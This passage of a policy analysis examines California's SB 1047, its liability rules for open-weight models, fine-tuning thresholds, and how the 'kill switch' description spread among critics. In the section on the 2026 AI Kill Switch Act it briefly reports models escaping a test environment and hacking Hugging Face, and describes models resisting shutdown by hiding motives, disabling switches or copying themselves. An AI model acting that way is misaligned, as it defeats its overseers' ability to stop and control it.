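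thezvi used these limits to reject the claim that the bill would kill open source because anyone can fine-tune a model to do harm. He argued that a developer would be liable only if its own failure to take reasonable care had caused or materially enabled the harm. If Meta could not take reasonable care and still publish a model, he wrote, that was a real problem for Meta to solve before the release.

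This answers the Chamber but only partly answers Lee, who worried about how a cautious company would judge its chances in court. The bill listed four things for a court to consider: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. These were "relevant but not conclusive", so a careful developer would have had a good defence but no guarantee of success.

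That uncertainty differs from strict liability, under which a careful developer would have no such defence. People who wanted strict liability did not think the bill provided it. Writing about the earlier "reasonable assurance" standard, the Institute for Law & AI argued that AI companies should pay for a catastrophe even if the attorney general could not prove that their safety plans were inadequate.

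Lee's question about benefits also has a fairly reassuring answer, because courts generally weigh the burden of a precaution and the usefulness of an activity when they decide what care was reasonable. The bill's four factors did not include benefits, but the list did not prevent a court from considering them. Meta could therefore have argued that its model helped defenders more than attackers. That argument would have been much weaker for a model that helped people make biological weapons, since defenders would be less able to use the same help to prevent an attack.

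Companies had no agreed way to measure these risks. In a letter to the Speaker of the California Assembly, House Science Committee Democrats described the standards, benchmarks and evaluations that the bill relied on as significantly underdeveloped. Without good tests, companies would have been unsure whether the bill allowed them to release many models, and it would have deterred more releases than its wording suggested.

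### What existing law already required

The bill's supporters replied that developers were already liable for careless releases. The *Section-By-Section Summary* pointed out that ordinary tort law, which lets people sue over harm, already requires everyone to take reasonable care. thezvi argued that the bill left companies free to make any release that was not careless, and that a release that would have been careless under SB 1047 was probably careless under existing law too, so the bill could not be what made it unlawful.

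The dilemma shows that the bill would have changed less than many critics assumed. But companies also care how likely someone is to sue and win, and the bill would have made both easier in several ways, some of which thezvi listed himself. The attorney general could have brought the case and sought a fine as well as damages. Published safety protocols and audits would have helped injured people find evidence of carelessness. The bill also made explicit that developers had to consider derivatives.

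The last change may have mattered most to open-weight developers. In an ordinary negligence case, a developer could argue that it was not responsible because a criminal had altered the model and used it in an attack. That argument is weaker when the developer could have foreseen the crime. A developer that had studied how criminals might alter its model, as the bill required, would have found it hard to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

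Ordinary tort law also mostly takes effect after someone has been hurt, whereas SB 1047 would have prohibited an unreasonably risky release in advance. Even if both laws treated a release as careless, a company that expected no harm might have gone ahead under tort law alone, but the bill would have made publishing the weights illegal in itself.

Ball also thought that broad liability waivers had been important to the success of open-source software, but the bill voided any contract term that waived liability for violating it. This loss mattered less than it sounds, because a waiver mainly protects a developer from its own users. A licence binds only the people who accept it, so a waiver would not have stopped a lawsuit by the attorney general or by a stranger injured in an attack.

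On direct costs, thezvi cited a small prediction market that gave an 81% chance that an audit would be available for less than $500,000. That is at most 0.5% of the computing cost of a covered model. The cost of an audit alone would hardly have led a company to keep its weights private.

### How the fine-tuning threshold changed

A developer's exposure also depended on how much others could change a model before the developer stopped being responsible for the new version. The bill set no limit until June 2024, and the rule then changed three times.

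| Version (2024) | Fine-tuning needed to shift responsibility | If the original took 10^26 operations | If the original took 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to May | No amount was enough | – | – |
| 5 June | More than 25% of the original computing power | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 20 June | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| August | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |

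Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, explained the 25% rule by saying that the developer had done most of the work on any version below that limit.

The fixed threshold of 20 June made it slightly harder for fine-tuning to shift responsibility for the smallest covered models, but much easier for large ones. It equalled the old threshold, 25% of the original computing power, for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and was lower for any larger model. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, it was 3%.

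Even so, the threshold gave developers little protection from people who wanted to remove safeguards, because removing them takes so little computing power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which proposed the fixed threshold, noted that the original developer would have to guarantee a model's safety against fine-tuning that used almost a third of the original computing power, and added, "It is not clear that this is possible."

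The committee cited leaked specifications, which it warned might be unreliable, indicating that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. It compared this with OpenAI's guidance that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens by the committee's estimate. On those figures, a user could begin to change the model with about one 65-millionth of its training data. Teaching a model a dangerous skill it lacks may take far more, but removing a refusal might not. No workable threshold could have made everyone who removed a refusal responsible for the result.

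The committee responded by letting a state agency adjust the threshold from 2027. But the amendment left developers responsible for lightly altered copies, which was the critics' main complaint.

In August, the legislature added the $10 million minimum to protect people who fine-tuned open models. According to the *Amendments Overview*, nobody who spent less would count as a developer. Only a person's own fine-tuning counted toward the minimum, so someone who made a small change to an already modified model would not have taken on a developer's duties.

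The $10 million minimum could also have left the original developer responsible for more modified versions of its model. It made no immediate difference, because 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning cost about $30 million at mid-2024 prices. If computing became five times cheaper, that much fine-tuning would cost only $6 million, and a company could do it without becoming the modified model's developer. thezvi expected the price to fall enough for the minimum to matter by January 2027.

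The possible drafting mistake in the definition of a derivative could have given an open-weight developer a useful defence, because cheap fine-tunes that remove safeguards might not have been derivatives. Relying on this defence would have been risky, because the developer's protocol still had to address fine-tuning of any size, and a harm could count under the bill if the original model had materially enabled it. A court might also have doubted that legislators meant to exclude the alterations that worried them most.

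The original developer would have kept some responsibility even after someone else heavily fine-tuned its model. Its protocol had to address the possibility that somebody would use the model to create another covered model capable of critical harm. A developer that ignored an obvious risk of this kind could have been careless, although the company that did the fine-tuning would have had its own duties and been the more natural target for a lawsuit.

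### The complaint that the bill let open models off lightly

Some people who worried about catastrophic risks thought the bill was too lenient on open-weight models. thezvi supported the bill but described the limit on the shutdown duty as a special exemption from an important safety requirement, because the duty didn't cover the copies that are hardest to stop.

"Special exemption" is a little misleading, because the limit applied to any copy outside the developer's control, including one stolen from a company that never published its weights. But open release is the main way such copies come to exist, so the practical point is right. Yoshua Bengio had a similar concern and argued, according to Kohler, that open models carry a risk of irreversible harm that a company cannot address by banning illegal activity in its terms of service.

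Because the bill did not require developers to shut down other people's copies of a model, the decision to release it became more important. A developer deciding whether a risk was reasonable would have had to consider how it could respond if it turned out to be wrong. The bill did not require developers to be able to recall a released model, but being unable to recall it would have counted against releasing one that might be dangerous.

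This also explains why Lee and Mowshowitz largely agreed about what the bill would do but disagreed about whether it was good. Lee quoted Mowshowitz as saying that if SB 1047 stopped a company from releasing a model, that was "a sign that they should have been stopped". Lee accepted this for a model that threatened human survival, but found it much less convincing for a model whose risks were closer to those of other useful technologies.

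### Which open-weight models would have been covered

The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* stated in August 2024 that no available model met the bill's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million.

The open-weight model closest to the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Lee reported Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 operations for training it, a little over a third of the threshold. He estimated that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million at the time.

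The operation counts for the other models in the table are estimates based on the standard rule that training takes about six operations per active weight per training token. For example, DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 37 billion active weights and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The costs all use Lee's mid-2024 rate.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Share of 10^26 | Estimated cost | Covered? |
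|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | $38 million | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% | $3 million | No |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5% | $5 million | No |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% | $3 million | No |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 3.1 × 10^25, assuming 50 trillion tokens | 31% | $31 million | Probably not |

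The cost estimates may be too low. DeepSeek valued the chip time for its final training run at about $5.6 million, well above the figure in the table. But even at twice Lee's rate, Llama 3.1 405B would have cost $76 million, below the dollar threshold.

Kimi K3 is the only uncertain case. With 104 billion active weights, it would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, roughly ten times as many as Kimi K2. This estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model improves by trial and error, which can use a lot of computing power. If Kimi K3 trained on 50 trillion tokens, the rest of its training would have had to use more than twice as much computing power as the initial training on those tokens for the total to pass the threshold.

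The Chinese models need so little computing power for their size because they use only a small part of the network for each token. Kimi K2 has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for each token, whereas Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its weights. Kimi K2 therefore took less than a tenth of the computing power to train, even though it has more than twice as many weights.

Lee considered this possibility in 2024. He thought that if companies kept finding ways to train better models with less computing power, they might never need to spend $100 million on one, and the bill would have little effect. He thought it more likely that costs would rise above $100 million but stay low enough for Meta to keep giving its models away. In that case, SB 1047 could have divided the market between powerful closed models and much weaker open ones. For the open-weight models in the table, his first scenario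 has been closer to what happened.

The table cannot show how the bill would have affected larger models that companies chose not to publish. A company planning an open model just above the threshold might have made it smaller to avoid the duties, or kept the weights private.

Falling prices would have let developers use more computing before reaching the bill's dollar threshold, which the state agency had no power to lower. At half the mid-2024 price, a developer could have used 2 × 10^26 operations before reaching it.

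## Who repeated the claim after each correction

Most of the prominent critics who called SB 1047's shutdown clause a "kill switch" without mentioning its limits did so in early August 2024, while the definition probably still had a gap. Fewer did so after the legislature corrected the text, and the clearest case is a September interview with a Stanford law professor. Many of these critics feared that a developer could switch off products that other people had built on its model. They weren't claiming that open-weight developers would be unable to comply.

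### Before 5 June: an assurance that went further than the text

People were already calling the bill a ban on open source by 20 May, when its author publicly denied that it was one. Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, wrote that developers had to be able to shut down their largest models only while they still possessed them, not "after they have been open sourced". He thought this made the provision friendlier to open-source developers than to closed ones.

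On 20 May, the bill's definition of full shutdown still covered devices belonging to "a person" and did not mention the developer's possession. Elsewhere in the letter, Wiener limited the duty to "original non-derivative developers", and sixteen days later the legislature replaced "a person" with very similar words. He may have been describing an amendment his office was already drafting, or he may have stated his intention as if it were already in the bill. He told readers he was considering changes to the bill, such as to the definitions of covered and derivative models, but he did not mention the definition of full shutdown.

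Critics who objected to the clause's breadth before 5 June were therefore objecting to the bill's actual wording, although the narrower reading was probably better. Wiener had offered an assurance, but it did not match the text of the bill.

### June and July: the first official corrections

The 5 June text supported Wiener's assurance for ordinary open releases, but it lasted only about two weeks. In its analysis for the 18 June hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection tried to correct "misconception" about the bill. It said the open-source community could "rest easy", because developers needed to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. However, the amendments it proposed in the same document applied that limit to derivatives but not to covered models, which gave readers a new reason to doubt the correction.

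Y Combinator came closest to making the full claim. According to a passage that Wiener quoted in his letter of 1 July, it warned that the bill's kill switch and safety evaluation requirements might amount to "a de facto ban" on developing open-source AI. This prediction was hedged and did not rest on the kill switch alone. Wiener replied that the kill switch requirement did not apply to open-source models outside the developer's control.

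In a letter on 2 August, one critic, Andreessen Horowitz, quoted Wiener's statement and pointed out that the control limit applied only to derivatives. The firm overstated what this gap meant, but it had at least compared the correction with the bill's text. The letter is good evidence that the July version had not closed the gap.

Elsewhere in the same letter, the firm warned that start-ups relying on a covered model "may suddenly lose access" if the attorney general had the developer shut it down, a fear that soon became more prominent. The warning was fair for customers of a hosted service but wrong for start-ups running their own downloaded copies, which a court order against the developer would not normally have reached. The firm did not distinguish between the two.

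### Early August: Li, Lofgren and Wiener's reply

Fei-Fei Li's essay warning that people would hesitate to build on programs that somebody else could delete appeared on 6 August. Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote to Wiener the next day. Her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), carried more political weight than most criticism of the bill because she represented San Jose and was the committee's senior Democrat.

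Lofgren wrote that the bill would make developers "add kill switches to their AI systems", allowing them to turn a system off at any time. She predicted that this would "decimate the ecosystems that spring up around AI models", because no entrepreneur would build a product on a system that its developer could shut down. She treated compliance as possible and objected to its effects, rather than arguing that a developer would be unable to comply after publishing its weights.

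She also objected that developers would stop releasing open models if the law held them liable for other people's misuse. This objection concerned the bill's safety duties and would have been just as strong without the shutdown clause.

Lofgren accepted that the dangers of open models might conceivably justify a kill switch, but thought the evidence was against it. She cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which recommended monitoring open-weight models rather than restricting them. The report supported her general position on open release but was not evidence of what SB 1047 required. She did not quote the bill's definition of full shutdown.

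That omission mattered because the bill, as it stood on 7 August, already limited the duty to derivatives under the developer's control. A copy that an entrepreneur had fine-tuned or built into other software was a derivative, so Lofgren's description was least accurate for the products she was worried about. It was more defensible for an unmodified copy, since critics could still argue that such a copy was "a covered model". She was right that the developer could shut down products that used its hosted service, but it could do that without SB 1047.

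Wiener replied to Lofgren on 11 August that her description was inaccurate, that people often mistakenly called the provision a kill switch, and that a developer had no duty to shut down a model it no longer possessed, for example after open-sourcing it. He was probably right about how a court would have read the clause, but he overstated the case when he said the bill was clear on this point. The definition did not use his test of possession, as Lofgren's staff could have found by checking it. Andreessen Horowitz had identified this gap in a letter to him nine days earlier, and his reply to Lofgren did not address it.

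By 22 August, the legislature had applied the control limit to covered models too. Andreessen Horowitz's complaint may have prompted the change. The timing fits, but nothing in the public exchange establishes that it did.

### How the congressional criticism developed

On 15 August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Lofgren, wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill. They acknowledged that it was unusual for members of Congress to take a position on a state bill. An Assembly committee amended and approved the bill later that day, so the members of Congress were criticizing the July text, not the amended version.

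On open source, the members of Congress argued that it was unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do with their products", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). They also thought developers could not certify some outcomes without intruding on users' privacy. Both objections concern the duties of care, which extended to other people's copies, and neither depends on a shutdown capability. *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a San Francisco Chronicle report republished by Government Technology, summarized the letter as criticizing immature safety science and a focus on extreme harms.

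Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, came out against the bill the next day. In *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (Pelosi, 2024), she called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" and linked to Lofgren's letter of 7 August, the letter from the eight members, and Li's essay for the detail. The unqualified kill-switch description appears twice in those documents, which she linked to five days after Wiener replied to Lofgren.

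Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, answered the members of Congress and Pelosi the following week. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi wrote that the emergency shutdown requirement applied only to models within the original developer's control, and cited this as one of the bill's protections for open source. He accused the members of spreading misinformation and asked them to withdraw their opposition if the bill passed the Assembly.

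They did not withdraw it, but Lofgren's argument had already changed. On 19 August, she and Representative Anna Eshoo wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly that the amendments had improved the bill but that they still opposed it. The letter, also published by the House Science Committee Democrats, did not mention kill switches or shutdown. On open source, the two members argued that the bill would encourage companies to develop their most capable models in private. They also argued that the law would achieve little, because someone in another state could publish a dangerous derivative and Californians could download it.

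This suggests that the correction had some effect on the person who received it. The change may also have had other causes, such as the new recipient or the need to respond to amendments on other subjects. Lofgren did not retract her 7 August letter, and other opponents continued to cite it.

### Who cited whom

The California Chamber of Commerce began combining the criticisms almost at once. Its 9 August article quoted Li's warning that a kill switch would hold back students and researchers, then discussed Lofgren's letter (CalChamber, 2024).

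Later opponents drew on the same few documents. In late August, NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, published a joint letter to Newsom that quoted the eight members of Congress on users' privacy rights. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* lists eight organizations as signatories, including a start-up advocacy group and two associations of Bay Area employers. In its own letter to Newsom, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and a statement by Representative Ro Khanna.

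| Date (2024) | Document | Earlier criticism it cited |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Lofgren to Wiener | None by the bill's opponents |
| 9 August | CalChamber's article | Li's essay; Lofgren's letter |
| 16 August | Pelosi's statement | Li's essay; Lofgren's letter; the eight members' letter |
| 19 August | Lofgren and Eshoo to the Speaker | The eight members' letter |
| 27 August | Joint letter from NetChoice and seven others | The eight members' letter |
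| Before the veto | U.S. Chamber of Commerce to Newsom | Lofgren's letter; Khanna's statement |

Li's essay and Lofgren's letter, which appeared a day apart, spread the kill-switch description to much of the later opposition. Lofgren made nearly the same argument as Li but did not cite her. She could have taken it from Li, Andreessen Horowitz or conversations with people in the industry, or thought of it herself. The Chronicle wrote that the eight members' arguments seemed to echo those of Meta and venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen, and Gandhi made a similar complaint. Neither showed that any member had copied a particular document.

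Citing Lofgren's letter also doesn't prove that a later writer relied on its shutdown passage. Lofgren also objected to the state of safety testing and the neglect of present-day harms, among other things, and an opponent could cite the letter for any of these objections. But the citations kept an outdated description of the clause in circulation after the text had changed.

Some reports used the phrase without attributing it to anyone in particular. Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of opposition to AI bill 1047* (2024), a news summary from 13 August, listed the "kill switch provision" among the features that critics expected to stifle innovation, but did not explain in that list whose copies of a model the provision covered. The summary described the critics' arguments accurately but did not mention that the bill's author disputed the description.

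### After the August amendments

By 22 August at the latest, the shutdown requirement covered only models the developer controlled. Anyone who said after that date that it covered all copies was contradicting the text, which was unambiguous on this point.

On 6 September, three days after the date of the enrolled bill, a coalition led by CalChamber (2024) asked Newsom for a veto. In its opening paragraph, the coalition complained about "kill switches and full shutdown" mandates without mentioning whether developers controlled the models. The complaint was incomplete but not exactly false, because the final bill did require developers to be able to shut down their own models. It also directly followed a complaint about identity checks on cloud customers, so the coalition may partly have had in mind cluster operators, who did need a switch for other people's machines. In that passage, the coalition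 did not say the mandate would make open release unlawful.

Mark Lemley, who directs Stanford's programme in law, science and technology, came closer to saying so. In Stanford Law School's September interview *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, he said the bill would require AI companies to evaluate all their projects for catastrophic risks and to "code in an 'off switch'". He said the bill would be particularly hard on companies that release their code, because they could not track how others changed it or ensure that the switch still worked.

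Lemley's description was wrong about the final text in several respects. The bill applied to models costing more than $100 million, not to all AI projects, and it did not require anyone to write a switch into the model. Most importantly, a developer had no duty to keep a switch working in copies that other people had altered and were running themselves. Lemley's point about the difficulty of tracking changes was better supported, since a developer's safety protocol did have to deal with later modifications. He also noted that the bill had been amended to reduce the harm to open source, though he did not say how. He concluded that compliance would be "a significant burden", which is a weaker claim than a ban. But a reader who accepted his description of the off switch could easily have concluded that no open-source developer could comply.

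Lemley described the off switch when the interviewer asked for the main point of the bill, so that description was his own account of the text. He discussed open source later, in response to a question about technology leaders' concerns, and may have been summarizing their views.

Supporters of the bill also called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch." The Center for AI Policy's *Governor Newsom Must Support SB 1047* used the term while arguing that the requirement would not deter people from using open-source technology. Using the term therefore does not by itself show that someone misunderstood the clause.

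Other opponents did not raise the shutdown clause at this stage. KQED reported that Pelosi, criticizing the bill again on the radio, said it would not do the job and repeated that it was ill-informed. The joint letter of 27 August objected that the legislature's August amendments had reduced CalCompute, a planned public computing service for researchers, to a feasibility study, so its signatories had evidently followed the changes.

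Brookings did not publish the most thorough correction, an article on misrepresentations of the bill, until September, after the legislature had voted. Unlike Wiener, Brookings acknowledged the gap in the midsummer text. The supporters' section-by-section guide to the August text was also available by then, but it was a long summary of the whole bill, not a reply to this claim.

### The veto

When Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, he objected to how it selected which models to cover, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security. He did not rely on the shutdown clause. In his veto message, he described SB 1047 in general terms, as requiring safeguards and policies from developers and from companies that provide computing power.

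The kill-switch argument may still have influenced Newsom in private, since several of the letters that repeated or cited it were addressed to him, but he gave no sign of this in public. Lofgren did not mention the clause either when she welcomed the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). She said that AI rules should rest on empirical data and that the federal government should make them.

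### State laws after SB 1047

The next two major state laws on advanced AI did not revive the shutdown dispute, because neither requires developers to be able to shut down a model. Wiener wrote California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also focuses on safety plans and incident reports.

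Once there was no live proposal to debate, short descriptions of SB 1047 could leave out the shutdown clause. An online reference wiki that hosted a copy of Pelosi's statement in March 2026 summarized the bill as requiring safety testing and incident reporting, and did not mention shutdown.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July 2026. Its title uses "kill switch", the phrase Wiener had called misleading. OpenAI had disclosed that week that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's computer systems. In her 2024 statement, Pelosi had named Lieu as a leader of the congressional work on AI that she preferred to SB 1047.

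A 13 July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would direct the Department of Homeland Security to write rules requiring certain companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off all its users or particular accounts, and shut the model down. After a serious incident, such as a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, the department could order a company to use these powers. A company that violated the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

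The draft applies only to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. A company must also meet three conditions:

- It operates the system, or another system that incorporates it.
- It makes the system available to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or "other similar mechanism".
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

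A company that published a model's weights and ran no service of its own would not meet the first condition, so it would have no shutdown duty. A cloud company that earned enough from hosting somebody else's open model would have that duty, even if it had no part in training the model. Jeremy Howard proposed in 2024 that the law regulate the deployment of models instead of their release, and in this respect the draft is closer to his proposal than SB 1047 was.

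A harder case would be a company that spends $300 million on training a model, publishes the weights, and earns $1 billion a year from its own hosted version. The draft clearly covers this company. It would require the company to be able to stop the running of a covered technology "of such covered entity" and to "shut down such technology", but it does not specify whether that includes a copy downloaded by a stranger. SB 1047's final wording limited the duty to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", and the draft has no equivalent limit.

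A critic could therefore repeat Andreessen Horowitz's August 2024 argument that the weights are the same technology wherever they run. The narrow reading is again better, because the company's duty arises from operating a service, and most of the listed powers, such as suspending an account or slowing the model's responses, make sense only for a service. After a shutdown order, the company would also have to notify "each operator or user" as far as practicable, which suggests that Congress would expect some operators to be beyond the company's direct reach.

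The department could settle the question in its rules. Each year it would have to update the definitions of the companies and systems covered, considering, among other factors, how a model's weights "are made available". The draft does not say how this factor should affect coverage, so the department could use it to leave open-weight models out or to bring their publishers in.

According to the sponsors' summary, the Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. This wording is less precise than the draft, which covers companies that operate a service, and a reader could take it to include every developer of a large open-weight model.

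Even so, there is little sign that the open-weight objection returned in the first weeks after the bill appeared. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* instead raised the concern that a capable model might resist being switched off by hiding its motives, disabling the switch or copying itself across the internet. A developer whose model copied itself to other people's machines would face much the same problem as one that had published the weights, though not by choice. Lieu's case for the bill was also about hosted systems. On 6 August, in an interview reported by the Office of Ted Lieu (2026), he said that Congress needed to pass it that year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies.

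## Why the "kill switch" description lasted

The description lasted partly because the bill required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" but limited this to their own copies in a separate definition. "Kill switch" was also easy to remember, and a famous scientist had endorsed the most alarming reading of the clause. There is little evidence that anyone lied about it.

Seven explanations are worth testing. Several could be true at once.

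| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The text was ambiguous until August | Critics point to the gap in the definition and stop once the legislature closes it |
| The limit was in a definition | Readers with no stake in the bill leave it out too |
| "Kill switch" suggests a device inside the model | People who use the phrase write about built-in code, deletion or hacking |
| Supporters and reporters used the phrase too | It appears early, and in neutral or friendly writing |
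| Readers relied on a respected scientist | Later critics cite Fei-Fei Li instead of the bill |
| Opponents gained from the claim | Those with the most to gain rely on it most |
| Critics mainly feared liability | They still oppose the bill after the correction and mention the switch in passing |

### An unclear text and a limit that was easy to miss

The gap in the midsummer text gave critics a real argument, but few used it. Andreessen Horowitz did, while Li and Representative Lofgren did not mention the wording.

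Some criticism was out of date. On 19 August, Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) printed a statement by the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM. The Alliance made the full impossibility argument, writing that developers would have to be able to halt a model "and all derivative models" and asking how anyone could do this after strangers had downloaded it. But it also wrote that the bill covered models with "similar performance" to the largest ones. The legislature had dropped that test on 5 June, and the limit on derivatives dated from 20 June. The Alliance was probably describing a spring draft, so the midsummer gap does not explain its mistake.

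Nor can ambiguity explain descriptions that left out the limit after 22 August, such as Mark Lemley's.

The bill's layout also helps explain why the description lasted. The legislature rewrote the definition of "full shutdown" three times but kept the requirement to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". California bills begin with an official digest. In this one, the only hint of a limit was the phrase "as defined", which was added in June and was still the only hint in a late version of the bill. Someone who read only the digest would not have learned whose copies the duty covered.

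Writers with no obvious stake in the bill also left out the limit. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech summarized the passed bill as requiring a full shutdown capability for "each covered model". Fortune (2024) described the requirement as a way to pull the plug on a potentially unsafe model.

A reporter who noticed the limit could still apply it to the wrong duty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), the attorney general could hold developers liable for harm by models "they directly control". The shutdown duty was limited to models under the developer's control, but developers' duties of care extended to other people's copies.

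The layout explains the missing limit, but not why some critics added that the switch would be inside the model or that somebody could use it to delete a downloaded copy.

### What the phrase suggested

A kill switch is normally part of the machine it stops, and several critics took the name literally. Li wrote that models would have to "include" one. Lofgren wrote that developers would "add" them to their systems, and Lemley wrote that companies would have to "code in" an off switch. Andreessen Horowitz called kill switches "pieces of code" that hackers could exploit. A company could have met the bill's shutdown requirement by turning off its own machines.

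The bill's own wording also contributed to this mistake. A duty to "implement the capability" before training sounds like a duty to build something into the model. The California Chamber of Commerce made the mistake even while using the bill's term, "full shutdown", when it complained in June that developers would have to build the capability into their models.

The phrase also led to a different misreading. In its letter opposing the bill, the National Venture Capital Association listed using a "kill switch" to disable a model among the bill's penalties, alongside fines and prison (NVCA (2024)). The association had some basis for this, because the July text let a court order a shutdown. But it confused that court power with the requirement that every developer be able to shut down its model.

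Reporters were using the phrase two months before Li's essay. In early June, Slashdot's *California AI Bill Sparks Backlash from Silicon Valley Giants*, which summarized an Ars Technica report, listed a "kill switch" among the bill's requirements. The legislature had already closed the gap by the time the Assembly voted on 28 August, but Ars Technica's headline after the vote, reposted as Slashdot's *California Legislature Passes Controversial 'Kill Switch' AI Safety Bill*, applied the phrase to the whole bill.

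Marcus and Brookings both used the phrase "kill switch" while correcting the claim, and both added that the requirement covered only models under the developer's control. People could therefore use the phrase without making the mistake, but it made the mistake easier to repeat, because a reader who remembered only the name would forget that limit.

### Reliance on Li, money and liability

Li's reputation helped the claim spread among politicians and business groups. The day after her essay appeared, CalChamber promoted it in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, a headline that opens with her nickname. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that members of Congress cited the essay prominently and that Nancy Pelosi described Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic".

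But Li did not start the argument. The AI Alliance's version was different from hers, and by 1 July Y Combinator had warned of a "de facto ban". Li also opposed the bill before she wrote the essay. In early June she told Bloomberg Law that it was "troubling" because it might concentrate AI in a few large companies (*AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, 2024).

Both sides had documented financial ties. Andreessen Horowitz told Senator Wiener that it held investments in nearly 100 AI development firms, including open-source developers. According to Lovely, it had also invested in Li's AI company, and her essay did not disclose this. Bloomberg Law reported that the Stanford institute Li co-directs received money from Google and IBM. Goldman reported that the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organization sponsored the bill, had funding from Open Philanthropy, a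 foundation that makes grants to reduce risks from AI. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

Financial interest helps explain who fought over the bill and how hard, but not why they chose this argument. Meta had more to lose from a ban on open weights than almost any other company, yet The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported that Meta's objection was that developers would release less if they expected to be held liable for everything others did with their code.

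Fear of liability better explains why the description lasted. Bloomberg Law had already reported in June that this fear underlay the claim that the bill would kill open-source AI. In late August, the joint letter that NetChoice published conceded that supporters had adopted several amendments "in good faith", but said these could not fix a bill that regulated development instead of misuse. A narrower shutdown clause gave such critics no reason to change sides, and so little reason to check whether their example was still accurate. NetChoice's *Flicking the Kill Switch on California's AI Leadership* named kill switches and liability for misuse in the same sentence, and the CalChamber coalition also mentioned them together in September.

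This best explains why so few critics retracted the claim. It does not excuse them, since a critic with a sound objection to liability could have raised it without the "kill switch" claim.

### The charge of deliberate deception

*Lies and deception*, which Garrison Lovely also co-wrote, made the most direct accusation of dishonesty, saying that Andreessen Horowitz had built its campaign on "misleading claims and outright lies". One of its two main examples was the claim that the shutdown provision would kill open-source AI. The article quoted Wiener's July denial and said the firm's campaign had continued to rely on the claim anyway.

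The rest of the case concerned the firm's other claims and how they spread. The firm had said the bill required developers to prove that their models "can't possibly" be used for hazardous purposes, but the bill asked for reasonable assurance and specified that this did not mean certainty. In November 2023, the firm had told President Biden that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of knowing how AI models work internally, was "resolved". One of its partners later retracted the claim. According to the article, the firm's claims about SB 1047 then gained credibility as Li, members of Congress, Pelosi and finally OpenAI repeated or cited one another. The firm did not respond to a request for comment.

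The firm had answered similar accusations in its 2 August letter to Wiener. It rejected the label "fearmongers" and said its concerns came from a plain reading of the bill. Its argument about the shutdown clause relied on the gap in the definition.

That answer is fairly strong for this one claim. Lovely relied on a statement by Wiener about derivatives, while the firm's argument was about covered models. The firm quoted the bill selectively, but it probably wasn't lying, since it cited the relevant section and put its reading in writing to Wiener, the bill's author, who was best placed to rebut it.

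The accusation is stronger for the claim about proof, which the bill's wording directly contradicted. A firm that exaggerated one provision may well have been careless about another, but that is indirect evidence. Lovely's article has no direct evidence that the firm lied about the shutdown clause, such as an internal message accepting the narrow reading or a statement repeating the broad one after 22 August.

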